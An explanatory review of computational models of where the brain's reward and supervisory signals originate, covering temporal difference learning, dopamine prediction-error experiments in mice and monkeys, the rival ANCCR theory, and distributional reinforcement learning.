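# How the brainstem and hypothalamus generate reward and supervisory signals: computational models

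## What a reward signal is and why its source is a separate question

Reinforcement learning is a theory of how an agent, such as an animal or a computer program, learns by trial and error to obtain more reward. Computer scientists developed it as a family of algorithms. Since the 1990s, neuroscientists have also used it to explain the activity of dopamine neurons, cells in the midbrain that fire more when an animal gets something better than it expected. The theory specifies in detail how an agent should use reward, but leaves almost entirely open where the reward comes from. In an animal, some circuit has to produce it, and much of the evidence points to the hypothalamus and the brainstem, evolutionarily old regions beneath the cortex that monitor and regulate the body. Researchers build computational models of these regions to work out what the regions sense and how they turn it into signals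 the rest of the brain can learn from.

### A thirsty mouse and two odours

Experimenters often train thirsty mice to tell two odours apart. *Activation of the dopaminergic pathway from VTA to the medial olfactory tubercle* describes a version in which only one of the odours was paired with water. A mouse in such a task typically licks at a spout after both odours at first, but with practice it licks only after the odour that predicts water.

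Reinforcement learning cuts the session into moments. The *state* is everything about the present moment that the learner can use to predict and choose: which odour is in the air, how long ago it appeared, how thirsty the animal is. *Reward* is a single number for each moment, positive if something good happens, negative if something bad happens and zero most of the time. *Value* is a learned prediction of future reward. Bech, Crochet and colleagues (2023), in *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, write it as

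V_t = E(r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …)

where r is the reward at each moment, E is the average over what might happen, and γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. Suppose water counts as a reward of 1, arrives three moments after the odour, and γ is 0.9. For a fully trained mouse the good odour then has a value of 0.9³, or about 0.73, before any water has touched its tongue. If the spout delivers water only half the time, the value falls to about 0.36. The other odour has a value of 0. Temporal difference (TD) learning is an algorithm that reaches such numbers by correcting each prediction with the reward and the prediction that follow it. What drives the correction is the reward prediction error (RPE), the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward predicted before.

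The *reward function* is the rule that produces the numbers r. In the example, it is the assumption that water counts as a reward of 1. If the experimenter swaps the odours, the mouse's values become wrong and it has to relearn them, but the reward function doesn't change, because water still gives a reward of 1.

People often call the water itself the reward, which blurs the distinction between the object and the number. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, recommend the term "reward signal" for the number and keep "reward" for the object or event, as psychologists do. In *Dopamine dynamics in nucleus accumbens across reward-based learning*, water caused a fast, prominent rise of dopamine in thirsty mice and a much smaller one in sated mice. Dopamine doesn't reflect only the reward signal, but this result is hard to explain if the signal depends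 only on the water and not on thirst.

### Primary and learned reward

Once the mouse has learned the task, the good odour also becomes a reward, and the animal will learn new behaviour to get it. Psychologists call this secondary or conditioned reward, and money is the usual human example. Innate circuitry produces primary reward without the animal first having to learn that the event is good. In the terms above, primary reward comes from the reward function and secondary reward comes from value.

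Primary and learned rewards are harder to tell apart by observation than their definitions suggest. According to *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, both go with similar choices and similar dopamine responses. Psychologists found useful tests while debating curiosity. Clark Hull's drive theory, influential in the mid-twentieth century, traced all motivation to bodily needs such as hunger or to things that animals had learned to associate with relieving those needs. But monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window, and hungry rats will sometimes explore a new space instead of eating. Singh and colleagues describe two pieces of evidence against the idea that such behaviour gets its appeal from an association with food or comfort. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned to associate exploration with much else. Exploration also keeps its appeal, whereas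 a learned reward loses its power ("extinguishes") unless the primary reward keeps following it.

Neither test is conclusive, because a newborn has already had some experience and an association that fades slowly enough can look permanent. Still, most psychologists accepted the conclusion that curiosity is built in. So primary reward doesn't have to involve a bodily need, and a reward function that covers only food, water and warmth is probably incomplete.

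### Supervisory signals

A reward signal indicates how good or bad an outcome was. Some learning circuits receive a more specific signal, called a supervisory signal, which indicates what their output should have been.

When food lands on the tongue, circuits in the brainstem trigger salivation by reflex. A second circuit that receives the smell of the food a few seconds earlier could have started salivation in advance, and the reflex provides the correct output for that circuit after the fact. If the circuit's output was 0.2 and the correct output was 1.0, the error is +0.8, which gives both the direction and the size of the correction. If the only feedback were a reward of 0.3, it would not indicate whether more saliva would have been better or worse, or whether saliva affected the result at all, since the reward might have come from a well-timed lick. The circuit would have to vary its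 output over many trials and keep the outputs that led to more reward.

A supervisory signal requires a right answer somewhere in the brain. The brain gets one for salivation within seconds, but it usually has none for which way the animal should have gone to find water, so the animal has to rely on reward instead.

The standard biological example is the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that fine-tunes movement. In the Marr–Albus–Ito model, which *A theory of cerebellar learning as spike-based reinforcement learning* summarises, climbing fibres carry error or teacher signals that weaken particular synapses on the cerebellum's Purkinje cells. *Classical conditioning drives learned reward prediction signals in climbing fibers* lists more recent evidence that the same fibres also carry reward predictions and TD errors. Classifying a signal therefore requires knowing how the receiving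 circuit uses it, as well as which fibre carries it.

A reward or supervisory signal is *ground truth* if innate circuitry sets it and does not merely copy a learned prediction. Salivation triggered by food on the tongue qualifies, but salivation triggered by the second circuit's prediction of food does not. An *innate evaluator* is genetically specified circuitry that takes in sensory signals or learned predictions and outputs reward or supervisory signals. Most models in neuroscience have one such output, reward. But according to the account in Asterisk, Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has proposed perhaps hundreds or thousands of distinct supervisory signals, each training its own learned predictor.

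### The parts of the brain involved

The human brain has only about 400,000 dopamine neurons, most of them in two small neighbouring regions of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area (VTA) and the substantia nigra. Many of them fire in a burst when reward comes unexpectedly and pause when expected reward fails to come, so theorists identify their activity with the reward prediction error (RPE). Researchers now disagree about how much this theory explains about dopamine. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* describes a field split over whether to amend the theory or abandon it.

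These neurons project mainly to the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain that helps to select actions and, on most accounts, learns values. The VTA mainly supplies its lower part, the nucleus accumbens, and the substantia nigra its upper part. The striatum also receives input from the cortex and thalamus about what the animal senses and does. Bech and colleagues review experiments on slices of mouse brain in which dopamine strengthened a synapse even when it arrived up to a second after the synapse had been active. This tolerance for delay is useful to the mouse at the spout, because the water arrives after the sniff and the lick that earned it.

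The amygdala, in the temporal lobe, learns which cues go with good or bad outcomes and helps produce bodily reactions such as freezing. The hypothalamus lies at the base of the forebrain and regulates hunger, thirst, temperature, mating and aggression. It works closely with small neighbouring structures that lack the usual blood-brain barrier, so neurons there can measure the concentration of the blood directly.

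Strictly speaking, the brainstem includes the midbrain and therefore the dopamine neurons, but in discussions of where reward comes from, "brainstem" usually refers to the sensory and reflex centres around and below those neurons. One of these centres, the nucleus of the solitary tract, receives the nerves from the tongue. Another, the parabrachial nucleus, receives taste and pain information and projects to the VTA and substantia nigra. *The parabrachial nucleus is a critical link* cites an experiment in which destroying this nucleus blocked the rise in forebrain dopamine that tastes normally cause.

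However, a wiring map alone won't identify the source of reward. Dopamine neurons also get direct input from the cortex, striatum, amygdala, hypothalamus and many brainstem centres. Some of that input may carry primary reward, and some must carry learned predictions, which are also needed to compute the reward prediction error.

### Who writes the reward function

In a game-playing program, an engineer decides what counts as reward. DeepMind's 2013 program learned Atari games from changes in the score, and its designers chose to count every gain as +1 and every loss as −1, whatever the size. The same learning algorithm would also have run with other reward values.

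Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, describe this indifference as both a strength and a weakness of the theory. Its algorithms require only that rewards stay within some bound, so they apply equally to food, electrical brain stimulation or points in a game. But the theory doesn't explain why those things are rewarding. Most models of animals don't either. As Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) observe in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, the model's designer decides in advance what counts as reward. In the mouse example, the designer assigns water a reward of 1.

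No one writes an animal's reward function for it. Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, calls it an "oddly frequently overlooked point" that the environment provides no evaluation even of food or liquid. The usual textbook diagram encourages this mistake by showing an arrow that carries reward from the environment to the agent. Singh and colleagues redraw the diagram with an external and an internal environment. The external environment is the world, the agent is only the part of the animal that learns and decides, and the internal environment is the rest of the animal, including the systems that generate reward. In this scheme, all reward signals originate inside the animal, and the reward function is a part of its biology that experimenters can look for.

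Behaviour alone is a poor guide to the source of reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, note a circularity in theories of conditioning, which say that animals seek reward and define reward as whatever animals seek. Dopamine recordings don't resolve this if the modeller assumes the reward and tests only the learning rule. Two people could fit the same recordings with the same TD algorithm and still disagree about why water is rewarding to a mouse. Even if the RPE theory of dopamine were wrong, the mouse's brain would still need a way to tell good outcomes from bad ones.

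It's tempting to answer "evolution" and stop. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, contrast the engineer's reward function with the biological one, which researchers ultimately attribute to evolution. Theories that derive reward from bodily needs get closer to a mechanism, they argue, yet these too defer to evolution for their setpoints, the levels at which the body tries to hold variables such as blood sodium. Evolution may well explain why a reward function exists. That is a different matter from what the function is or which neurons carry it out, and a model can succeed at one while leaving the others blank. So it helps to put four source questions to any model:

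1. What does the brain sense?
2. What function turns it into reward?
3. Which cells compute that function?
4. What fixed the function's form?

### The source questions and the taste of water

Water has no strong flavour, so it is not obvious what the brain senses in the drop at the mouse's spout. Zocchi, Wennemuth and Oka (2017), in *The cellular mechanism for water detection in the mammalian taste system*, found that taste cells known for sensing acid also respond to water, and that silencing them abolished the taste nerves' response to water. The brain also monitors water when it reaches the gut and later when it dilutes the blood, so a model has to specify whether the reward depends on signals from the mouth, the gut or the blood.

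Zocchi and colleagues engineered mice so that light activated the acid-sensing cells on the tongue, and let the mice trigger the light themselves. Thirsty mice "drank" the light vigorously although there was no water, but mice short of food or salt did not. The function must therefore combine the signal from the tongue with thirst specifically, not need in general. Its exact shape is still undetermined, because the results fit both a reward proportional to thirst and one that switches on above some threshold.

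The cells that do the combining are only partly known. In *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, Grove and colleagues (2022) traced the slow effect of absorbed water. Inhibitory neurons in the lateral hypothalamus relay information about the body's hydration to the VTA, and thirst neurons in the subfornical organ, which samples the blood, control the strength of that signal. The fast response to water on the tongue must take a quicker route, and Bech and colleagues still list how water becomes rewarding to a thirsty mouse as an unsolved problem.

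Researchers disagree most sharply about what fixed the reward function's form, and therefore about whether the taste of water is a primary reward at all. In *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning*, Weber, Yee and colleagues (2025) argue that primary reward from food and fluids arises only after swallowing, from signals about energy, nutrients and hydration. On their account, earlier signals from the mouth are secondary or "proxy" rewards that speed up learning but cannot sustain it. Dayan similarly treats taste as a quick first estimate that later digestion can confirm or cancel, but in his scheme evolution may have built in that estimate. Grove and colleagues provide good evidence that the later signal matters. In their experiments, rehydration without drinking by mouth drove robust learning, which required dopamine neurons in the VTA.

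Newer evidence suggests that learning also shapes the early signal. *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation* (Liu, Namkung and colleagues, 2026) used sham drinking, in which water passes through the mouth but does not rehydrate the animal. Sham drinking quickly inhibited thirst neurons in proportion to the amount drunk, and the inhibition lasted for tens of minutes. This effect faded with repeated sham drinking, as a learned prediction would under extinction, so mice apparently have to learn that water in the mouth is followed by water in the blood.

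It is not yet clear whether the pleasantness of water is also learned. Reward is different from relief of thirst. Thirsty mice worked to have their taste cells stimulated, but Yuki Oka, the senior author of the taste-cell study, stresses in Caltech's *Sour Taste Cells Detect Water* that the stimulation does not relieve thirst. The mice's licking at a light does not show that the reward is innate either, since they had presumably drunk water every day of their lives. It would help to test whether that licking also fades over many days in which the light never brings water.

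## How dopamine neurons turn reward into a prediction error

Whatever makes water rewarding to a thirsty mouse, the mouse still has to learn which odour predicts it. On the standard account, dopamine neurons drive that learning by broadcasting the reward prediction error. TD learning has its own version, the TD error, which the brain can compute without waiting to see how everything turns out:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

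The animal moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r on the way. V(s) and V(s′) are the learned values of the two states, and γ is the discount rate. The sum r + γV(s′) is a second estimate of the value of s, made one moment later with slightly better information. Subtracting the first estimate, V(s), gives the error δ. The learner then changes V(s) to V(s) + αδ, where the fraction α is the learning rate.

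### The error moves from the water to the odour

In the example of the mouse at the spout, let the water be worth 1, γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5. Each trial has two states, the odour and a short pause that ends with the water, and both start with a value of 0. The value of the wait between trials stays at 0 because the odour comes without warning.

| | Error when the odour starts | Error when the pause starts | Error when the water comes |
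|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Trial 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Trial 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

On trial 1 the water is unexpected. The error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and half of that raises the value of the pause to 0.5. On trial 2 the step from odour to pause produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 before any water comes, and half of that raises the odour's value to 0.225. The water now produces an error of only 0.5, and the value of the pause rises to 0.75. On trial 3 the arrival of the odour produces an error for the first time, 0.9 × 0.225, or about 0.20. After many trials the pause has a value of 1 and the odour 0.9, and only the arrival of the odour still produces an error. If no water then comes, the error at the end of the pause is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

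The odour gets its value from the pause, which got its value from the water one trial earlier, with no direct link between the odour and the water. This lets TD learning bridge long gaps using only neighbouring moments. Critics can test this, because the error must pass through the pause as it moves back from the water to the odour.

### Schultz's monkeys

Around 1990, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. *A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning* (Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski, 1996) describes one experiment in which a monkey reached into a covered box. The neurons fired when the monkey's fingers touched a piece of apple, but not when they touched a bare wire, and the arm movement alone had no effect. When the box's door reliably opened first, 77% of the neurons fired at the door opening and did not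 respond to the food.

The best-known version used a light, a lever and a drop of fruit juice. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reports that most dopamine neurons at first fired just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired at the light instead and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light and with no other event to mark the time. This drop corresponds to the last row of the table and the −1 for the dry spout.

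The neurons' response to a cue also depended on whether its timing was predictable. In two of the tasks that Montague and colleagues review, an instruction light showed the monkey which lever to press and a second light signaled when to press it. After training, the neurons responded to the second light if the delay between the lights varied from 1.5 to 3.5 seconds, but not if it was always one second. TD learning explains the difference, since an event that comes at a predictable time gives no new information about reward.

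To get the timing of the dip right, Schultz and colleagues had to assume that the light triggers a chain of internal signals, one for each moment after it, each with its own adjustable weight. They admitted that almost nothing was known about how a brain would do this. Much of the later dispute stems from that assumption, because a modeller who can choose these internal states freely can make TD learning fit many results.

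### A circuit that computes a difference

The 1997 model also assumed that dopamine neurons receive the change in value, γV(s′) − V(s), already computed. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, looked for where the brain computes this change. Their preprint, *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, provides the most direct evidence so far that dopamine neurons and the striatum together do something like TD learning.

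Water stimulates learning all over the brain, so the group replaced it with light. They engineered dopamine neurons in the VTA of mice to fire under a red laser, and ran an optical fibre to the neurons' axons in the lateral nucleus accumbens. For each mouse, they calibrated the laser against the response to an 8-microlitre drop of water. The laser followed one odour on 75% of its trials, and nothing followed a second odour. The mice trained for up to 30 days.

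Dopamine in the accumbens gradually began to rise at the first odour and to dip when the laser failed to come, and the response to an expected laser pulse shrank. Mice without the light-sensitive protein showed none of these changes. The accumbens has two main cell types, D1 and D2 neurons, named after the dopamine receptors they carry. Recordings suggested that the D1 neurons carried the prediction. They came to respond more strongly to the odour that predicted the laser and stayed more active through the rest of the trial, as a value signal should, but they didn't respond to the dopamine itself. The D2 neurons showed no such change.

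The group then ran the reverse test in untrained mice. They stimulated the D1 neurons with seven patterns of light pulses, including steady trains and upward and downward ramps, and measured how the dopamine neurons responded. The D1 neurons followed each pattern closely, but the dopamine neurons responded mainly to changes in it, with a burst when D1 activity jumped up and a dip when it stopped. A downward ramp produced a burst at the start and then a long suppression.

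Campbell and colleagues describe this as a filter with two phases. A brief pulse of D1 activity first excites dopamine neurons and then, slightly later, inhibits them. At any instant, therefore, the newest D1 activity counts positively and the activity just before it counts negatively, which is roughly γV(s′) − V(s). In continuous time the filter's output is

dV/dt + ln(γ) · V

apart from some smoothing and scaling. With γ equal to 1 the second term disappears and only the rate of change is left. With γ below 1 the logarithm is negative, so steady D1 activity should hold dopamine neurons below their baseline, and more strongly the higher the activity. That is what happened during three-second trains at 5, 10 and 20 pulses per second. It makes sense as a prediction error too: if a reward really were getting closer, its value should be climbing, so a flat value is mildly bad news. A model with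 γ fixed at 1 fitted the data substantially worse.

Their estimate of γ was about 0.53 per second, close to the 0.56 that other researchers had measured in mice performing a task, although another group had found about 0.9. Discounting at 0.53 is so steep that a reward ten seconds away keeps only about 0.2% of its value, yet mice learn about rewards at least that distant. The paper suggests that many dopamine neurons, each with its own discount, could together discount future rewards less steeply, an idea related to distributional codes.

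Another reason for caution is that, after weeks of training, the responses to the odour and to the missing laser were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water. This may be because the laser reached only one side of the brain, but a natural reward may also bring something the laser lacks. The study also did not identify the wiring behind the filter. D1 neurons are inhibitory, so they presumably excite dopamine neurons by silencing other inhibitory cells, perhaps in the midbrain or by way of the ventral pallidum, another structure deep in the forebrain.

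In Mesa (2026), *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, the psychologist Kauê Costa adds that the group measured facial movements after the odours but didn't show that the stimulation changes what mice choose. The mice were also awake, so other brain regions could have contributed. These objections weaken the claim that the two cell types are sufficient for learning. They matter less for the finding about the filter, which appeared in untrained mice and in the firing of individual dopamine neurons.

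### A rival that looks backwards

TD learning is prospective, because the animal stores what each cue predicts. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposed that animals mainly learn in the opposite direction, by searching their memory for what came before an important event. The theory comes from Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory in San Francisco and is called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), for adjusted net contingency for causal relations.

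Suppose a tone sounds 100 times and sucrose follows it ten times, and sucrose never comes without the tone. Looking forwards, the tone is a poor predictor, since it leads to sucrose 10% of the time. Looking backwards, the association is perfect, because the tone came before every drop. An animal that has stored only the backward association can still work out the forward one with Bayes' rule:

P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

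With ten rewards for every 100 tones, that gives 1 × 10/100, or 0.1. The "net contingency" is how much more often the cue comes before the reward than it would by chance. The adjustment allows for causes the animal has already found. In ANCCR, dopamine signals that an event's cause is worth learning. This signal often looks like a prediction error because a cue that causes reward itself becomes an event whose cause is worth learning.

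Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests for which the two theories make different predictions, measured dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens, and found that all eleven results favoured ANCCR. In the simplest test, they gave drops of sucrose at random times to mice that had never been in an experiment. TD predicts that the dopamine response to sucrose will start high and fall slightly as the mouse comes to expect sucrose in that place, but the response rose. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so they did not seem to be slowly learning that sucrose is good.

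Two other tests bear on the worked example. In the first, mice received two cues in sequence before sucrose, and the experimenters silenced dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward. This should have stopped the first cue from gaining value, just as the odour in the table would have gained none without the error at the pause. Every mouse learned anyway, and the first cue came to evoke dopamine. In the second test, the experimenters looked for an error moving step by step from the reward back to the cue. They didn't find one, although they acknowledge that another recent study had.

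The group also lengthened the delay between cue and sucrose from three seconds to nine. The mice adjusted their licking, but the dopamine response to the cue hardly changed. If every dopamine neuron had Campbell's discount factor of 0.53 per second, the response should have shrunk to about 2% of its earlier size. The two groups recorded from different parts of the accumbens, and a mixture of discount factors would predict a smaller drop, but a single steep discount looks untenable.

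It is less clear how much this counts against TD learning in general. Jeong and colleagues concede that they can't rule out every possible choice of states, but argue that unlimited freedom to choose them makes the theory unfalsifiable. Joe Paton, a neuroscientist in Lisbon, said in The Transmitter that his group had repeated the tests with TD models and could explain most of the data. In his view, the 2022 paper refuted one version of the theory, not the whole class. Namboodiri accepted the point but replied that no single version accounts for all the known results. His complaint is fair, because a theory that needs a new set of states for every experiment predicts very little in advance.

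### Free water and signalled water

Uchida's group answered with an experiment on contingency, the degree to which a cue changes the chance of reward (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025, *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*). They trained mice on an odour, A, that was followed by water 75% of the time. They then added water to previously blank trials. One group of mice received this water without a cue, while another received it after a new odour, C.

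Water still followed odour A 75% of the time in both groups. Both groups also got the same extra water, so about half of all drops now came without odour A before them. Simple contingency and a simple backward association therefore fell equally in the two groups. But only the mice that got the extra water unannounced licked less to odour A. Their dopamine response to the odour also fell sharply, while it fell only slightly in the mice whose extra water was signalled.

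TD learning can explain this if the wait between trials has its own value, which we ignored in the worked example. Suppose odour A has a value of 0.8 and the wait has a value of 0.1. The error when the odour starts is then 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.62. If free water can come at any time during the wait, and this raises the value of the wait to 0.4, the error falls to 0.32, even though the odour still predicts the same reward. If odour C announces the extra water, waiting without an odour has a lower value than when the water comes unannounced.

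But the explanation depends on how the modeller represents the wait between trials. TD learning predicts no change in either group if the model has no states for the wait, and a fall in both if its states time the whole interval perfectly. Qian and colleagues also trained artificial neural networks on the task with TD learning, and the networks developed states similar to those of the best hand-built model without anyone specifying them. This partly answers the objection that the hand-built states were chosen to fit the data.

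In January 2026, Namboodiri's group replied with *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026), arguing that mice partly treat two cues for the same water as one. If so, water after odour C still has "a cue" before it, which protects the memory of odour A, while water with no cue does not. They see a sign of this generalisation in how quickly Qian's mice learned about the second cue. The idea is plausible, but it does not follow from ANCCR and has to be added to it, much as a choice of states has to be added to TD learning.

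Their own experiment is stronger evidence. Mice learned that two tones, A and B, each brought sucrose half the time. One group then heard only tone A, without sucrose, until they stopped licking in response. A second group heard the same unrewarded tone A mixed with tone B, which still brought sucrose. When the experimenters restored the original rule, the first group relearned tone A within a few trials. The second group took about as long as they had to learn it originally, and 40% never relearned it. According to the backward account, each drop of sucrose without tone A weakens the memory that A comes before sucrose, but tone A without sucrose does not. Suppressing dopamine when sucrose arrived on tone B trials preserved the rapid relearning. The kind of neural network that Qian and colleagues had trained with TD learning did not reproduce the difference between the groups.

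A month later, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) from the same laboratory published *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. They paired a tone with sucrose either once a minute or once every ten minutes. The first group of mice needed about 94 pairings to learn and the second about nine, so both took roughly the same total time. When only half of the tones brought sucrose, mice needed about half as many rewards, which suggests that learning speed depends on the time between rewards, not between tones. However, mice that got sucrose once an hour needed 3.6 trials to learn, more than the 1.3 expected if the number of trials were inversely proportional to the time between rewards.

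ANCCR implies such a rule because the backward association changes only when a reward arrives. If rewards are rare, each one must change the association more so that it covers the same period of recent experience as the animal's running estimates of how often cues and rewards occur. Burke and colleagues gave TD learning the same rule by scaling α. This improved the fit, but the model still took too long to learn at wide spacing, and they consider the change ad hoc because nothing in TD learning requires it.

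They also found that dopamine responses to the tone appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials, but dips for missing sucrose appeared only after about 107. The table shows the reverse order. After trial 1 the pause has a value of 0.5, so a dry spout on trial 2 would give an error of −0.5 before the odour evokes any response. A TD model that learns the timing of reward late might avoid this reversal, but not if its error also has to move back gradually through the delay.

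The two sides also disagree about ramps, the slow rises in dopamine that sometimes come before a reward. Campbell and colleagues interpret ramps as the derivative of a value that climbs ever faster. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* reports that the interval between trials determines whether ramps appear, which has no obvious explanation in TD learning.

Standard TD models have some trouble explaining the speed and order of learning. But the circuit result concerns only what dopamine neurons do with input from the accumbens over a second or two. Namboodiri told Mesa that the result does not "totally rule out" ANCCR, because his model also involves a difference between the current state and the previous one. Uchida doesn't claim that all reward learning depends on TD learning, or even on dopamine. Uchida's laboratory produced both the circuit result and Qian's result,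 and Namboodiri's produced most of the evidence for ANCCR, so it would help if someone outside these two laboratories ran the experiments.

### Where r comes from

Like most models of learning in animals, both theories take reward as given. Schultz and colleagues list what a brain would need to compute a TD error, starting with access to a measure of reward value, r(t). In their diagram, r(t) reaches the VTA from outside the model, and in their simulation they set it to 1 at a fixed time step. Montague and colleagues let r(t) stand for rewarding or important events "in the world and within the organism", but they don't model its source.

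The 1997 article states that the value of a reward depends on the animal's internal state, but its equation has no separate term for hunger or thirst. It also notes that dopamine neurons respond in the same way to apple and to juice. An animal with only that signal might learn to approach food when it is thirsty, so the article concludes that other structures must analyse what kind of reward has arrived. Some circuit must therefore put food and drink on a common scale before reward affects these neurons.

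In Campbell's main experiment, the reward is a laser stimulus that replaces the burst of dopamine water would have caused, and the experimenters decided how much to give. The laser bypasses the tongue, thirst and every cell that might combine the two. This isolated the prediction for study, but the experiment could not have shown how the brain computes r. ANCCR doesn't explain that computation either. Jeong and colleagues assume that some stimuli are "innately meaningful", and they give sucrose an incentive value without deriving it. Neither theory answers any of the four source questions.

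Nathaniel Daw, a computational neuroscientist at Princeton, told Mesa in June 2026 that it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value.

Campbell's group trained thirsty mice with real water and then silenced the lateral accumbens with the drug muscimol. The dopamine response to the odour shrank and the response to expected water grew, as if the mice had lost part of their prediction. The response to unexpected water didn't change. So this part of the accumbens seems to supply the prediction, while the signal that water has arrived reaches dopamine neurons by another route, possibly through their inputs from the hypothalamus and brainstem.

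## Distributional models: one reward, many predictions

In the standard theory, every dopamine neuron broadcasts the same error, computed from the same prediction, and any difference between neurons is noise. But the neurons do differ, as one early study of their responses to reward probability noted in a footnote. Distributional reinforcement learning, a family of algorithms from artificial intelligence research, might explain the purpose of these differences. It replaces the single prediction with many, some optimistic and some pessimistic, which together describe the full range of possible rewards.

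### Optimistic and pessimistic units

Suppose an odour brings a reward of 10 on half of its trials and nothing on the other half. Ordinary TD learning uses the same learning rate for good and bad surprises, so its prediction settles around the average, 5. A distributional model contains many predictors, or units, and gives each one two learning rates:

V ← V + α⁺δ when the error δ is positive

V ← V + α⁻δ when the error δ is negative

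If nothing else follows the reward, δ is simply the reward minus V. Rewarded trials then raise V by α⁺(10 − V), and unrewarded trials lower it by α⁻V. Both kinds of trial are equally common, so V stops drifting when the two changes cancel:

α⁺(10 − V) = α⁻V

Solving for V gives 10 × α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻). The fraction α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻) is the unit's asymmetry, τ, so the unit settles at 10τ. A unit with τ = 0.2 learns four times as fast from negative errors as from positive ones and settles at 2. A unit with τ = 0.8 settles at 8. At that value, a reward produces an error of +2 and a missing reward an error of −8, but the unit gives positive errors four times the weight, so the two balance.

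| | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction if the odour always brings 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Prediction if it brings 0 or 10 with equal odds | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Error if the 0-or-10 odour unexpectedly brings 5 | +3 | 0 | −3 |

The three units together can distinguish a guaranteed 5 from a gamble between 0 and 10, but the balanced unit alone can't. The last row implies that the same drop of water should excite some dopamine neurons and inhibit others.

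Such a unit settles at a value that statisticians call an expectile. Expectiles generalise the mean (τ = 0.5) as quantiles generalise the median, and the full set of expectiles determines the whole distribution. A unit that used only the sign of the error, not its size, would settle at a quantile instead. If α⁺ were three times α⁻, for example, it would settle at the upper quartile, where rewards fall short of the prediction three times as often as they exceed it.

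When further states follow, unit i computes its own TD error,

δ_i = r + γV_j(s′) − V_i(s)

where V_j(s′) is a random draw from all the units' predictions for the next state. The rest of the algorithm is ordinary TD learning.

This small change improved artificial agents considerably, even when they still chose actions by the average prediction. A simulation in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) suggests why. Two neural networks were trained on pictures of dogs, which led to a reward of −1 or +3 with equal odds, and of birds, which always led to +1. Because the average rewards were equal, the network trained with ordinary TD didn't learn to tell dogs from birds. The distributional network learned the difference, and it adapted much faster when dogs began to bring +3 every time.

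### Neurons that disagree about the same drop

The team, mostly from DeepMind, tested the idea on recordings that Uchida's laboratory had already made from the VTA of mice. In one task, a mouse received one of seven volumes of liquid at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. For each of 40 dopamine neurons, the team estimated the reversal point, the volume at which the neuron's response changed from a dip to a burst. Under the standard theory, every neuron should have the same reversal point.

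The lowest reversal points fell between the two smallest volumes and the highest between the two largest. A 5-microlitre reward raised the firing of 13 neurons significantly above baseline and pushed 10 significantly below it. Reversal points estimated from half of the trials predicted those from the other half (a correlation of 0.58). The mouse with the most recorded neurons showed the same split, with 6 of 16 above baseline and 5 below, so differences between animals can't fully explain it.

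In a second task, three odours signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reward. Of 31 dopamine neurons, 10 had a response to the 50% odour that was significantly closer to their 90% response (optimistic), and 9 had one significantly closer to their 10% response (pessimistic). Chance would produce about three such neurons in total. Inhibitory neurons in the VTA, which probably supply the prediction that dopamine neurons subtract, showed a similar mixture.

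Reversal points could differ for many reasons, but under the distributional model, a neuron with a high reversal point should also respond more steeply to positive errors than to negative ones, because that asymmetry made its prediction optimistic. Dabney and colleagues measured the slope of each neuron's response above and below its reversal point and found the expected correlation, both across all mice and within the mouse with the most recorded neurons.

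The researchers then tried to decode the reward distribution from the neurons. They treated each neuron's reversal point as V and its asymmetry as τ, and searched for the reward distribution with those expectiles. The resulting curve had several peaks and was close to the real distribution of volumes. The search considered only rewards within the range that the mice had received. Without that limit, the result was similar but more variable.

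In a 2016 report on the same recordings, the laboratory had argued nearly the opposite, that dopamine neurons share a common response function. The reanalysis used only the period from 200 to 600 milliseconds after the reward, because an initial burst occurs whatever the reward's volume. That choice is reasonable, but it means the distributional signal belongs to the later part of the response.

### Other explanations for the diversity

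In their supplement, Dabney and colleagues simulated several simpler explanations. Random noise doesn't produce reversal points that agree across two halves of the data. A constant offset in a neuron's firing disappears when the analyst subtracts the baseline. An offset combined with a ceiling on firing rates does produce reliable but spurious differences in reversal points, but it makes the correlation between reversal point and asymmetry negative, whereas the correlation in the recorded data is positive. Much of the argument therefore depends on this correlation, which comes from only 40 neurons. The correlation can also be an artefact of fitting straight lines to curved responses, though it remained when the team fitted curves instead.

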